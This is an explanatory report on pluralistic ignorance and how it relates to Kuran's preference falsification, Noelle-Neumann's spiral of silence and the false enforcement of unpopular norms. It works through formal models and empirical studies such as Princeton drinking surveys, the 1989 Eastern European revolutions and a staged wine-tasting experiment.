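# How pluralistic ignorance relates to preference falsification, the spiral of silence and unpopular norms

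## What is pluralistic ignorance, and does it need silence or lies?

Pluralistic ignorance is a shared mistake about what other members of a group privately think. In the textbook example, a lecturer asks for questions and nobody raises a hand, although every student is lost. Each student concludes that the others have understood. Psychologists, sociologists, economists and political scientists use the idea to explain why groups keep up practices that most of their members would like to drop.

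Pluralistic ignorance is a systematic error, shared across a group, in its members' *second-order beliefs*, which are their beliefs about what other people privately think. A person's *private attitude* is what they think or want, as they would report it with no social pressure. Their *public expression* is what they say or do in front of others, including saying nothing.

One person who alone misjudges what a group thinks is therefore mistaken, but this is not pluralistic ignorance. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, treats the error as a property of groups, seen in the average gap between the attitudes members hold and those they ascribe to one another. The false consensus effect is the habit of assuming that others resemble oneself, and it appears instead as a correlation between people's own views and their guesses about others. The two can occur together. Suppose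 60 percent of a town favours a new school, supporters guess that 40 percent do, and opponents guess 20 percent. Each side's guess leans towards its own view, but the town's average guess is still too low.

### The term and its rival definitions

In 1924, the American social psychologist Floyd Allport described an "illusion of universality" of opinions. He reasoned that people need to know how those around them feel but have to infer it from limited evidence. The term "pluralistic ignorance" first appeared in a 1931 book by Allport and his student Daniel Katz. Katz had surveyed college students and found that most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet consistently voted to keep them out. These members thought they were in the minority.

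Later writers define pluralistic ignorance differently. Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen, in *On the rationality of pluralistic ignorance*, sort the definitions by strictness. The loosest requires only one individual who wrongly thinks that everyone else disagrees. A stricter one requires every member of the group to make that mistake. Their own, the strictest, also requires every member to act against his or her private view and to treat the others' actions as strong evidence of what the others believe. *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* adds that people must act this way because they fear social consequences. Centola, Willer and Macy, sociologists who model unpopular norms, require only that a majority privately reject a norm and wrongly assume that most others accept it.

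Whether pluralistic ignorance needs silence or lies depends partly on how it is defined. Bjerring and colleagues imagine fifty new students who have never met. All of them dislike drinking, but they infer from a stack of party invitations that the others enjoy it. Bjerring and colleagues don't call this pluralistic ignorance, because nobody has yet acted or watched anybody else act. They make misleading behaviour necessary by definition. The broader definition used here includes the fifty students and leaves open whether a group can misjudge itself while its members say what they think.

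### Campus drinking, segregation and climate

The best-known demonstration is a set of four studies of student drinking at Princeton University, published in 1993 by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (the author of the 2023 review). They asked students how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student felt. In all four studies, students rated the average student as much more comfortable than themselves. The average student can't be more comfortable than students are on average, so either the students misjudged their peers or they understated their own comfort. Prentice and Miller took the first view. They also found that male students shifted their attitudes towards the norm they perceived, while female students tended to feel estranged from the group.

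Prentice and Miller offered two possible reasons why a student who is faking enjoyment doesn't suspect the others of faking too. Students may fail to see that other people's behaviour is misleading, or they may not realise how pro-drinking their own behaviour looks. Philosophers have since disagreed about whether the mistake is reasonable. Bjerring and colleagues think it can be, because a room full of cheerful drinkers is a lot of evidence and one's own pretence is only a single case. *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* replies that one's own pretence is also a reason to discount other people's behaviour as evidence. An adviser who applauds a murderous dictator's plan out of fear has good reason to think that the other advisers would applaud whatever they believed, so their applause is almost no evidence of what they think. The penalty in a lecture hall is milder and the inference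 weaker, but the paper argues that a student who knows his own silence is misleading should still suspend judgement about what everyone else's silence means.

In work published from 1975 on, the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman showed that white Americans overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation. Many had changed their own minds during the civil rights years but did not think their neighbours had. Miller reads this as one reason discrimination outlasted the decline in prejudiced attitudes, because people who no longer backed segregation went along with it in the belief that most of their white peers still supported it.

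*The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) opens with a more recent example, a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine percent said they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, but respondents guessed on average that 43 percent of their compatriots would. The average guess was too low in every country.

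The gap is huge, but its cause is less clear. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes five studies by Tiede, Maur and Betsch with more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. Across a range of policies and habits, people guessed too low where the true share was large and too high where it was small. Guesses drift towards the middle on all sorts of quantities, so some of the climate gap may be ordinary estimation error rather than a social effect. In one of the studies, 37 percent of participants said they would donate 1 percent of their income to an environmental charity, and 4 percent did so. Participants estimated these shares at 34 and 23 percent, so they were nearly right about what others said but greatly overestimated what others did. Whether people underrate or overrate their fellow citizens thus depends on whether their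 guesses are compared with what others say or with what others do. The large survey compared guesses with what others say, so it is good evidence that people misjudge others' stated willingness, but weaker evidence of a hidden readiness to pay.

### A state with several possible causes

Pluralistic ignorance means that a group's beliefs about itself are wrong in a common direction at a given moment, whatever the cause. Princeton students may have acted insincerely in front of each other. At Vassar College in the early 1970s, students overestimated how liberal their peers were. Charles Korte, the psychologist who studied them, attributed this to a minority of very liberal students and teachers who were sincere but more vocal than the rest.

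This report compares four theories, each of which concerns a process and answers a different question. Timur Kuran studies *preference falsification*, in which social pressure leads people to publicly express preferences they do not hold. He asks why people do this and why a seemingly solid order can collapse without warning. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's *spiral of silence* addresses how one side of a dispute can fade from public view when its members feel outnumbered. Centola, Willer and Macy ask why people would press others to follow a norm they themselves dislike. Michael Chwe, who works on *common knowledge*, asks what people must know about each other's knowledge before they can act together.

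### Honesty, silence and falsification in one equation

Earlier formal models mostly held private attitudes fixed and set each person's second-order belief equal to the average behaviour that person observed, so any error about others could only come from the behaviour people showed. Gavrilets and colleagues let actions, attitudes and second-order beliefs change separately, so second-order beliefs can also be wrong for other reasons.

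In their model a population faces an old norm and a new one. Each person has a private attitude y between −1 (firmly for the old norm) and 1 (firmly for the new), and a second-order belief z, on the same scale, about the average attitude of the others. The person then picks an action x: 1 is public support for the new norm, −1 is public support for the old, and 0 is silence. For someone who privately prefers the new norm, x = 1 is honest and x = −1 is falsification. The person takes whichever action gives the highest utility:

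u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂zx

Here b is the material benefit of siding with the new norm, and c is the loss from taking any public stand. The weight k₁ is how much the person cares about acting in line with their own attitude, and k₂ is how much they care about acting in line with what they think others want. A person who stays silent always gets a payoff of zero.

In this example, a person mildly favours the new norm (y = 0.4) but believes that the others lean against it (z = −0.6). We fix b = 0, c = 0.1 and k₁ = 0.5, and vary only the weight the person gives to what they believe others think.

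| k₂ | Utility of x = 1 | Utility of x = 0 | Utility of x = −1 | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.24 | speaks honestly |
| 0.4 | −0.14 | 0 | −0.06 | stays silent |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | supports the old norm |

The private attitude is the same in every row. Honesty is the best choice when k₂ is below about 0.17, silence is best between there and 0.5, and falsification is best above 0.5. If speaking itself carried no penalty (c = 0), the person would switch straight from honesty to falsification at k₂ = 0.33. The belief z matters as much as the pressure does. If this person had thought that the others shared the attitude of 0.4, honesty would have been the best choice at every value of k₂. So a wrong belief about others can cause silence and falsification as well as result from them.

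After each round of action, people revise their attitudes and second-order beliefs. Their attitudes move towards what they have just done, which is how the model represents cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of acting against one's views), and towards the average behaviour of those who took a side. Their second-order beliefs move towards that same average and towards their own attitudes, since people tend to project their views onto others. The benefit b can also influence attitudes and beliefs directly.

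Gavrilets and colleagues measure pluralistic ignorance and preference falsification separately. Pluralistic ignorance, I, is the gap between the population's average attitude and its average second-order belief. Preference falsification, Φ, is the share of people whose action contradicts their attitude, so that x and y have opposite signs. Silent people are not counted in this share. Φ is slightly broader than Kuran's concept because it includes anyone who backs the new norm against their own convictions just to collect the benefit.

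The scores are separate, so I can be large while Φ is zero, as a calculation with invented rates shows. Suppose everyone starts with a faint preference for the new norm, y = 0.1, and correctly believes that the others average 0.1. With b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, everyone speaks up for the new norm and means it throughout. In each round, attitudes move 30 percent of the way to 1, while second-order beliefs move 10 percent of the way to the behaviour people see and 10 percent of the way to the person's own attitude. (The calculation leaves out the direct effect of b on attitudes and beliefs.) After three rounds the average attitude is 0.69, but people think it is 0.39. The gap stays at about 0.30 for another round and shrinks to 0.14 by the tenth.

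In simulations with 10,000 agents who differ from one another, pluralistic ignorance rises and falls in the same way, but falsification declines steadily from the start and can be very low while pluralistic ignorance is still substantial. Pluralistic ignorance peaks earlier and higher in "loose" cultures, where norms are flexible and people give more weight to their own attitudes. It rises and falls more slowly, and lasts longer, in "tight" cultures, where k₂ is high. Both scores eventually go to zero if everyone observes the whole population, but local pockets of error can persist when people see only their neighbours in a network.

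So on the broad definition, pluralistic ignorance needs neither silence nor lies, but it is unclear how much this settles. In the small calculation, everyone knows which norm the others prefer and errs only about how strongly they prefer it. Centola, Willer and Macy would not call that pluralistic ignorance, since no one has misjudged the majority. The lag matters more when average opinion is crossing from one side to the other, because beliefs about it may then stay on the wrong side for a while.

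The result also depends on the assumption that attitudes change faster than beliefs about others, and Gavrilets and colleagues have not measured either rate. They chose simple linear and quadratic formulas to link cultural tightness to the model's weights, and they fitted nothing to data. They also don't fix how long a round lasts, and say that 500 rounds could represent two or three months of recycling decisions or decades of exposure to the abortion debate. Their model leaves out the loud minorities and skewed news coverage that other researchers blame for the same errors.

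They do argue that the model accounts for existing surveys. For instance, people underestimate support for affirmative action for women in countries where most people support it, and overestimate it where only a minority does. One might expect this if beliefs trail behind a shifting average, but Tiede, Maur and Betsch attribute the same pattern to guesses drifting towards the middle. A single survey cannot distinguish the two explanations. Repeated surveys might, because a gap caused by lag should close once opinion settles, whereas one caused by poor estimation should persist for as long as support stays far from 50%.

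## Why do people hide their opinions, and when do they stop?

In the model of Gavrilets and colleagues, people weigh their own attitude against what they think others privately want. The economist Kuran described a similar trade-off in the 1980s, while trying to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. But the people in his model care about what others will say and do in public, because rewards and punishments depend on it.

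### Reputation against integrity

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, places a government at 0 on a line and an opposition at 1. A person's private attitude x can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 means complete agreement with the opposition. In public, everyone picks one of the two sides. Kuran leaves out the option of supporting neither because he assumes neither side rewards independents.

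Joining either camp brings reputational benefits, such as camaraderie and safety from punishment, which grow with the camp's share of open support. People who join the camp they like less also lose some integrity, and they lose more the wider the gap between their private attitude and public position. The wish for a better government doesn't affect which camp they join, because one ordinary person's support is too small to affect who rules. Kuran's 1995 book does include a preference over the outcome, but, as Rasmusen explains in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* (1996), it has little effect on people who don't think they can influence the result.

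A person therefore sides with the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here S is the share of people the person expects to oppose the government openly. F is the reputational benefit of joining the opposition, and f is the reputational benefit of joining the government. N is the value of integrity, which rises as the person's public position gets closer to their private attitude. As S rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks. The value of S at which the person switches is their *threshold*.

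A simple example with invented numbers shows what changes the threshold. Let each camp's benefit equal its share of support, give the government an extra advantage g (it controls jobs and police), and let N(x) = nx. The threshold is ½ + g/2 + n(1 − 2x)/2. With g = 0.4 and n = 0.5, someone who agrees completely with the opposition still waits until 45 percent of the population openly oppose the government. Someone in the middle waits for 70 percent, and a convinced loyalist waits for 95 percent. If the government loses its advantage, all three thresholds drop by 20 points, even though nobody's private opinion has changed.

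Rasmusen doubts the integrity term because many people don't have a strong desire to express themselves. Without it (n = 0), everyone in this example would have the same threshold of 70 percent and would switch sides together. Kuran responds to a similar model by citing Iran, where the Shah's supporters deserted him at different times and some stayed loyal at great risk even after he fell.

### Ten people and a tipping point

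Kuran's best-known illustration comes from "Now Out of Never", his 1991 article on Eastern Europe. Ten people have different thresholds, and each joins the opposition once a large enough share of the ten has done so. The third row below is a further variation.

| Thresholds (percent) | Open opposition stops at |
|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90% |
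| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 20% |

In the first row, one person opposes the government whatever the others do. This puts opposition at 10 percent, but the next two people need 20 percent before they join, so nobody follows. If one of those two thresholds falls to 10, that person joins and opposition reaches 20 percent. The third person then joins, then the fourth, and so on until only the person with a threshold of 100 is left. In the third row, the second person also has a threshold of 10, but the third needs 30 percent, so opposition stops at 20 percent.

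Opposition in the first society could also have settled at 90 percent if two people had opposed the government at the outset, for whatever reason. The same ten people, with the same private attitudes, can therefore almost all support the government in public or almost all oppose it.

Kuran's 1989 paper measures how close a large society is to such a switch by its *revolutionary potential*, which is the size of the possible jump in public opposition minus the push needed to start it. In one of his examples, public opposition can settle at zero or at 80 percent, and it grows only if people come to expect more than 50 percent, so the potential is 0.3. In another, the opposition has become better at rewarding its supporters, perhaps with foreign money. The tipping point is 20 percent and opposition then grows to 100 percent, so the potential is 0.8. In both cases the government starts with unanimous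 public support.

Discontent can raise this potential, but it may not be enough to start a revolution. Kuran gives an example in which 20 percent of people agree completely with the opposition and still nobody protests, because nobody gains by being first. In that case, a revolution needs a change in what people expect of others, or in the rewards and penalties. In the ten-person example, where one person is already protesting, a second person's change of heart could trigger one.

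### Eastern Europe in 1989

Most people in Eastern Europe did not expect the revolutions of 1989. Kuran's 1991 article cites a poll that the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, took in East Germany a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. Five percent of respondents said that a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 18 percent said they had, but not so soon. Seventy-six percent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

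Kuran argued that many citizens had been feigning loyalty. When Mikhail Gorbachev made it seem unlikely that Soviet troops would rescue the region's governments, opposition became less dangerous and people's thresholds for joining it fell. Success in one country then encouraged people in the next. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) adds that in both Kuran's account and that of the political economist Susanne Lohmann, citizens of an authoritarian state know little about each other's views or about the state itself, and the first protesters give them information about both.

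Thresholds may explain only part of what happened in 1989. East Germans took to the streets in 1953 and Hungarians in 1956, but troops stopped them. In 1989 most of the governments did not fire on protesters, only months after China's government crushed the protests in Beijing. Kuran's model can treat this restraint as a fall in the penalty for opposition, but much of the explanation then lies in why the governments held back, which the model takes as given.

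The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp used surveys from 1990 to show that East German protesters had overestimated their chances of changing the regime. This is another difficulty for Kuran's model, in which citizens disregard their effect on the outcome and so are not motivated by hope of success. However, the surveys were conducted after the regime had fallen, and protesters' beliefs do little to explain why other people stayed at home.

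A more general complaint is that nobody can see a person's threshold until that person acts, and after a revolution anyone can find thresholds that fit. Kuran treats this difficulty as a consequence of the theory. If people hide their attitudes, governments, spies and revolutionaries should all fail to see the revolution coming. Afterwards it should look inevitable, because people voice the grievances they had hidden. In September 1977, a CIA study described the Shah of Iran's position as very secure, 16 months before he went into exile. Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted that the revolt would succeed, and in December 1978 his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April.

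This reply explains the failed forecasts, but it also makes the theory hard to refute. *China at the Tipping Point?* (2013) drew on threshold models and judged that the resilience of China's authoritarian regime was approaching its limits. The Communist Party still rules China in 2026, which is as consistent with Kuran's model as a collapse would have been. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* simulates Kuran's theory, filling in details he left open, and finds that with some refinements it generates rare but sweeping cascades. The simulation shows that the theory can produce the historical pattern, but not that real citizens behave this way.

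### Hiding what everyone already knows

The ten-person example doesn't depend on what people know about each other's private attitudes. Suppose that nine of the ten detest the government and that all ten know this from years of private conversation. Open opposition can still stay at 10 percent, because the police punish what people say in public and each person expects the others to go on professing loyalty. They are right about each other's private attitudes, so there is no pluralistic ignorance, but most of them are falsifying their preferences. They are also right about how the others will behave in public, and this expectation keeps them from opposing the government openly.

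The Czech playwright and dissident Václav Havel described something close to this in a 1978 essay. A greengrocer puts a communist slogan in his shop window. He doesn't mean it, and passers-by don't think he does, but he could get in trouble for leaving it out.

In Kuran's historical cases, ignorance usually plays some part. Some high officials in Iran disapproved of the Shah's lavish celebration of 2,500 years of monarchy, but they said so only to family and close friends. Each might know of a few other critics without knowing how many more there were. Kuran thinks that exposing this hidden discontent can start a revolution, but in his model it does so by changing what people expect others to *do*. If everyone learns the truth and still expects the rest to stay loyal in public, S does not change. It may therefore matter whether people learn the truth privately or from a public announcement.

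### The spiral of silence

Noelle-Neumann, who directed the Allensbach Institute, developed her theory in response to a puzzle from West Germany's 1965 election. For months her polls had shown the two main parties close together, while a growing number of people expected the Christian Democrats to win. Late in the campaign, voters swung towards the expected winners, who finished with 47.6 percent to the Social Democrats' 39.3.

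In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), Noelle-Neumann argues that people hide their opinions because they fear isolation. She estimates from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments that about four-fifths of people are vulnerable to this fear. To avoid isolation, they watch which opinions are gaining or losing ground, using what she calls a "quasi-statistical organ". People who think their side is winning speak freely, while those who think it is losing grow quiet. Their silence makes their side look weaker than it is, so more of its supporters fall silent. The expected trend matters more than the current balance of opinion, so a confident minority may be more vocal than a majority that expects to shrink.

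The mass media play a large part in this, because people depend on them for almost everything they know about opinion outside their own circle. If the media present one view as dominant, people respond to that picture, accurate or not. Noelle-Neumann concluded that the media create public opinion as well as reflect it.

To test willingness to speak, she had interviewers ask people whether they would join in if other passengers on a long train journey were discussing a controversial subject. The surveys, mostly from 1971 and 1972, covered 12 topics and had 1,000 to 2,000 respondents each. Among people who expected socialism to establish itself in West Germany, 53 percent of those who welcomed the prospect would join the discussion, compared with 28 percent of those who feared it, although more people feared it than welcomed it. The gap remained among people interested in politics (67 against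 43 percent) and among those who were not (34 against 16 percent).

These figures fit the theory, but people who welcomed socialism in 1972 may also have been keener to argue for it, whatever they thought of the trend. Two other topics did not fit the theory. Opponents of West Germany's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, and supporters of the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss, were clear minorities but were at least as willing to talk as the majority. Noelle-Neumann called such people a "hard core" who no longer fear isolation. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the theory unless researchers can identify the hard core before asking who will speak.

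### Does feeling outnumbered silence people?

Fuchs, Gerhards and Neidhardt (1991), in *Öffentliche Kommunikationsbereitschaft* ("Public readiness to communicate"), put the train question to a West German sample in 1989. They asked whether respondents would give an opinion if a fellow passenger said that the government should send all asylum seekers from developing countries home at once. They analysed only respondents who thought the issue could cause a heated quarrel between friends, because Noelle-Neumann had limited her theory to morally charged subjects. They also compared each person's view with what that person thought the majority believed, whereas Noelle-Neumann had often used the majority view in the survey as a whole.

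The table gives average readiness to speak, on a scale from 1 to 7, for people who thought a given audience agreed with them and people who thought it disagreed.

| Audience | Agrees | Disagrees | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population now | 4.73 | 4.31 | 0.11 |
| The population in future | 4.63 | 4.77 | 0.56 |
| The mass media | 4.76 | 4.46 | 0.11 |
| People important to the respondent | 4.75 | 4.15 | below 0.01 |

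Fuchs and his co-authors concluded that their data refute the theory's central hypothesis. That conclusion is too strong for the present majority, because only 83 people in that comparison felt outnumbered. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.9 points, so a sizeable effect remains possible. The result for the future majority is more damaging to the theory, because Noelle-Neumann expected the largest effect there, but those who felt outnumbered were slightly *more* willing to speak.

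The one clear effect concerns people close to the respondent. Noelle-Neumann did not count this effect as support for her theory, because the theory is about an anonymous public. But it fits the idea that people fear isolation, since losing a friend is a more concrete threat than disagreeing with the nation. Fuchs and colleagues also found that people's readiness to speak depended on their interest in politics, how important they thought the issue was, and whether they believed they could influence the others in the conversation.

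Two meta-analyses suggest that the general effect exists but is small. Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan (1997) combined 17 surveys with more than 9,500 respondents and found an average correlation of about 0.05 between perceived support and willingness to speak. Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018) covered 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found an average of about 0.10, with stronger effects in conversations with family, friends and neighbours. The present-majority result in the 1989 survey works out at about 0.08, which is close to both averages.

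A spiral requires more than a small effect. Suppose that for each point of visible support a side loses, it loses another k points as more supporters fall silent. An initial loss of one point then grows to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) points. With k = 0.1 the total is 1.1 points, and with k = 0.5 it is 2. The side disappears from view only as k approaches 1. A correlation does not translate directly into k, but average correlations of 0.05 and 0.10 give little reason to think that k is near 1 in most disagreements.

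### Where the two theories part

In the second row of Kuran's ten-person example, each new opponent brings in one more, which corresponds to k = 1. Even when the average response across a society is weak, a movement can grow from 10 percent to 90 percent through a run of closely spaced thresholds. Kuran's theory therefore predicts long periods of calm and sudden jumps, while Noelle-Neumann describes a more gradual drift in which one side becomes steadily harder to hear.

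The two theories also differ on what people do under pressure. Kuran's model doesn't allow people to stay silent, while Noelle-Neumann's train passengers can. Which description fits depends largely on whether silence is safe. When the Shah set up a single party in the 1970s, politically prominent Iranians rushed to join, though many privately resented having to. The formula from Gavrilets and colleagues allows for both silence and falsification.

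Kuran's and Noelle-Neumann's accounts of motive overlap, but Noelle-Neumann's fear of isolation includes doubt about one's own judgement. Rasmusen thinks Kuran neglects this doubt, which may lead people to follow others simply because they trust their opinion. People who conform only to avoid punishment remain opposed in private and can say so again when the danger passes, but if people conform because they have begun to doubt themselves, there may be little hidden opposition left.

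Noelle-Neumann's "quasi-statistical organ" also seems to conflict with pluralistic ignorance because it implies that people read opinion well, but people can misjudge private attitudes precisely because they judge public expression well. Elihu Katz, a communication researcher, connected the two ideas in his 1981 essay "Publicity and Pluralistic Ignorance". He interpreted the theory to mean that people scan their surroundings for support, but the media they rely on distort the distribution of opinion. Even a majority may then think that it lacks support and withdraw from debate. Noelle-Neumann's own hypotheses allow for this, as she expects people to overestimate whichever opinion others display more often.

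Her figures on recognising East Germany suggest that much of the error in people's estimates of opinion came from the false consensus effect. In January 1971 West Germans were about evenly divided on the question, but 49 percent of supporters and 57 percent of opponents thought that most people agreed with them. Only about a fifth of each camp correctly said that opinion was evenly split. If both camps had simply been reading the same public signals, they should have erred in the same direction. Both camps judged the trend better. Seventy percent of supporters expected support for recognition to grow over the next year, while only 29 percent of opponents expected opposition to grow. West Germany signed a treaty with East Germany about two years later.

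## Why would people enforce a norm they dislike?

In Kuran's model, the penalty for dissent grows with the number of people who publicly support the other side, but the model doesn't specify who punishes dissenters. An *unpopular norm* is a rule that most members of a group follow publicly while opposing it privately. Fear of punishment explains why people obey such a norm, but not why they would punish someone else for breaking it, since every open breach brings the group closer to dropping a rule they oppose.

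*False enforcement* means pressing others to follow a norm that one privately opposes. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, argue that people do this to make their own obedience look sincere, an idea they draw partly from Kuran's 1995 book. A norm's real supporters often want more than obedience, because someone who obeys only to fit in may stop when nobody is watching. Pretenders therefore worry that others will notice they are pretending, and psychologists have found that people overestimate how easily others can tell. Criticising a rule-breaker is an easy way to look like a true believer. For example, an academic who can't follow a celebrated scholar's work may praise it anyway and sneer at colleagues who don't appreciate it, which adds to the pressure on everyone else who can't follow it.

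### A thousand agents on a grid

Centola and his co-authors built a computer simulation to test whether this motive could spread a norm that almost nobody wants. It has 1,000 agents on a grid, each responding to its eight neighbors. A few agents are believers, who follow the norm whatever happens. The rest are opponents, whose strength of conviction, S, is spread evenly from just above 0 to 0.38. At the start, all agents act on their private attitudes and nobody enforces anything.

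The net pressure on an agent is the share of its neighbours who press for obedience minus the share who press for defiance. An opponent obeys the norm when net pressure exceeds S, and also enforces it when net pressure exceeds S + 0.125. The extra 0.125 represents the burden of enforcing and equals the pressure from one neighbour in eight.

| Net number of neighbours enforcing | Net pressure | Opponents who obey | Opponents who enforce |
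|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 66% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.375 | 99% | 66% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 100% | 99% |

If three neighbours enforce the norm, for instance, an opponent also enforces it when S is below 0.25, which is about 66 percent of 0.38. Each additional enforcing neighbour therefore leads about another third of the opponents to enforce the norm, until almost all of them do.

Agents also enforce what they really want when their conviction, multiplied by the share of neighbours acting against their wishes, exceeds 0.125. Believers have a conviction of 1, so a believer enforces the norm when at least two of its eight neighbours break it, and stops when fewer do. Pretenders instead start enforcing the norm as it spreads, because the pressure on them to enforce it grows.

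### When the norm spreads and when it fails

Suppose there are five believers and 995 opponents, and every agent responds to the whole population. If the five believers enforce the norm, they produce a net pressure of about 0.005. Roughly 1 percent of opponents then obey, but none of them enforce the norm, so it spreads no further. When agents respond to the whole population, the norm spreads only if believers make up about a third of it, and a norm with that much support is hardly unpopular.

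Limiting agents to their eight neighbours makes no difference if the five believers are far apart. An opponent next to a single believer is under a pressure of 0.125, which may be enough to make it obey but is never enough to make it enforce, so the pressure doesn't spread beyond the believers' neighbours.

The result changes when the believers are next to each other. If three believers are in a row, the opponents on either side of the middle one touch all three, so they feel a pressure of 0.375, and about two-thirds of opponents would enforce at that level. Once those two enforce, the opponents next to them also have three enforcing neighbours, and false enforcement spreads across the grid. Eventually all the believers' neighbours comply and the believers stop enforcing, while the opponents continue to enforce the norm on each other. Adding an equal number of unshakeable opponents did not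 prevent this.

Having too many believers can also weaken enforcement. When believers are scattered at random and make up most of the population, they see so much obedience around them that they rarely enforce the norm, and small pockets of defiance survive. Centola and colleagues found conditions in which five believers could spread a norm that 500 could not.

In another experiment, they replaced some ties between neighbours with ties to random agents elsewhere on the grid. Replacing up to about 1 percent of ties had little effect. Beyond that, cascades became smaller and rarer, and above 10 percent none occurred. This is surprising because long-distance ties usually help things spread. One contact is enough to pass on a rumour or a disease, but an opponent needs pressure from at least two neighbours before enforcing the norm. On the original grid, two agents with one agent between them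 share three neighbours. If one agent's whole neighbourhood enforces the norm, the other is under a pressure of 0.375. Rewiring can leave them with only one neighbour in common, which lowers the pressure to 0.125, too little to make anyone enforce.

The last variation let opponents become believers after they had enforced the norm for long enough. In one typical run, every opponent was enforcing the norm by step 80, but it collapsed around step 560, and by step 600 two-thirds of the population openly defied it. The least committed opponents converted first. They then stopped enforcing, because they no longer had insincerity to hide and their new belief was too weak to make them enforce out of conviction. (A convert with S = 0.1 never does, because 0.1 × 1 is below 0.125.) This reduced the pressure on their more stubborn neighbours, who stopped enforcing the norm and then stopped obeying it.

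This result depends on assuming that converts hold their new belief as weakly as their old one. If they became zealous instead, they would enforce the norm whenever others broke it. Kuran expected the opposite result. According to *Modelling conditionally respected social norms* (Ross and Wang, 2025), he thought that an order built on preference falsification can last when people come to believe what they have been professing.

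### Imagined and real enforcement

Centola and colleagues take their title from Hans Christian Andersen's tale about an emperor who parades naked while his subjects praise his clothes. The subjects fear scorn from others if they don't, but the others are only pretending to see the clothes too. When a child laughs and nobody punishes the child, the pretence ends. Centola and colleagues connect this kind of imaginary enforcement with pluralistic ignorance. If people really do punish dissenters, though, a child who laughs gets scolded and everyone else learns that their fear was justified.

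In the simulation, a norm that people actually enforce can withstand some dissent. Suppose all eight of an opponent's neighbours enforce the norm, and one of them switches to pressing for defiance. Net pressure falls from 1 to 0.75, which is still above the 0.505 needed to keep even the most stubborn opponent enforcing. If three neighbours switch, net pressure falls to 0.25, at which about two-thirds of opponents would stop enforcing and a third would stop obeying. Open dissent can therefore still break the norm, but only if several people in the same neighbourhood dissent and hold out against pressure from everyone else.

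The role of false beliefs in this is less clear. Centola and colleagues call the cascade "a sampling problem" because, in their view, opponents who live near a cluster of believers see an unrepresentative sample of the population and conclude that the norm is popular. But the agents in the simulation have no beliefs about what others believe. They only count how many neighbours obey the norm, break it, or press others to do either. If every agent learned that 995 out of 1,000 opposed the norm, none would act differently. Scattering the believers or rewiring the ties stops the cascade because it changes how many enforcers each agent faces.

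Centola and colleagues acknowledge that random ties could be said to spread accurate information or to weaken social pressure, but their simulation supports only the second explanation. As in Kuran's model, learning what others privately think changes nothing unless it also changes how they behave in public.

However, the motive behind false enforcement seems to depend on beliefs about others, since people have little reason to prove their sincerity to those they know are faking. Perhaps they still have reason to do so if a few neighbours might believe in the norm and nobody can tell which. People may also punish those who fail to punish, as when a student honour code treats failing to report a cheat as an offence. In either case, real enforcement could continue without pluralistic ignorance, because people could know that most of the group privately opposes the norm and still have reason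 to enforce it.

Field evidence also casts doubt on the idea that local contact misleads people. Kitts (2003), in *Egocentric Bias or Information Management?*, studied five vegetarian housing cooperatives whose members sometimes broke the dietary rules in secret. Members generally overestimated support for the rules because people hid their lapses from everyone except confidants. But, as Centola and colleagues note, Kitts found that structures encouraging local interaction made members' perceptions more accurate, since people confess to close friends and close friendships tend to cluster. The simulation doesn't include this kind of confiding. Kitts studied what members believed, so the finding doesn't rule out false enforcement spreading through tight-knit groups, but it counts against describing the cascade as a sampling problem.

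Norms that rest on imagined enforcement may also last longer than Andersen's tale suggests. Ross and Wang argue that norms based on pluralistic ignorance tend to fade gradually, and they associate sudden collapse with preference falsification. Their example of gradual change is binge drinking at American colleges, which declined slowly as students' beliefs about it became somewhat more accurate. In *Growing Unpopular Norms*, Merdes (2017) simulated an unpopular norm that arose without any false enforcement. Agents join a growing social network and choose how to behave, and the norm they perceive lags behind their private preferences. Merdes compares this with Israel before its 1992 election, when people privately became more willing to return territory but their impression of the political climate barely changed. On this account, an unpopular norm can last for years without false enforcement,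 although Merdes expects one with weak sanctions to give way easily once people can say what they really want.

### A wine tasting with a hidden purpose

Merdes also objects that false enforcement is a very specific mechanism and hard to detect. Someone who successfully pretends to support a norm looks exactly like someone who believes in it. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, tried to get round this by comparing what people did in public with what they did anonymously.

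Fifty-two students took part in what they were told was a study of aesthetic taste, and a computer crash lost one student's data. Each student tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine from the same bottle, with vinegar added to the third. Before rating the wines, the student saw ratings presented as those of four other tasters, which were simulated. All four rated the second wine far below the first, although the two were identical, and three rated the second below the one with vinegar. After the student had answered, a fifth simulated taster gave the first two wines the same rating.

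Twenty-seven of the 51 students (53 percent) rated the second wine below the first. All the students then graded the other tasters' skill. The researchers told a random half that their grades would be public and the other half that they would be anonymous. Among students who had gone along with the group, those grading publicly graded the lone dissenter below the other tasters, while those grading anonymously graded the dissenter above them. Students who had not gone along with the group did not favour the majority in either condition.

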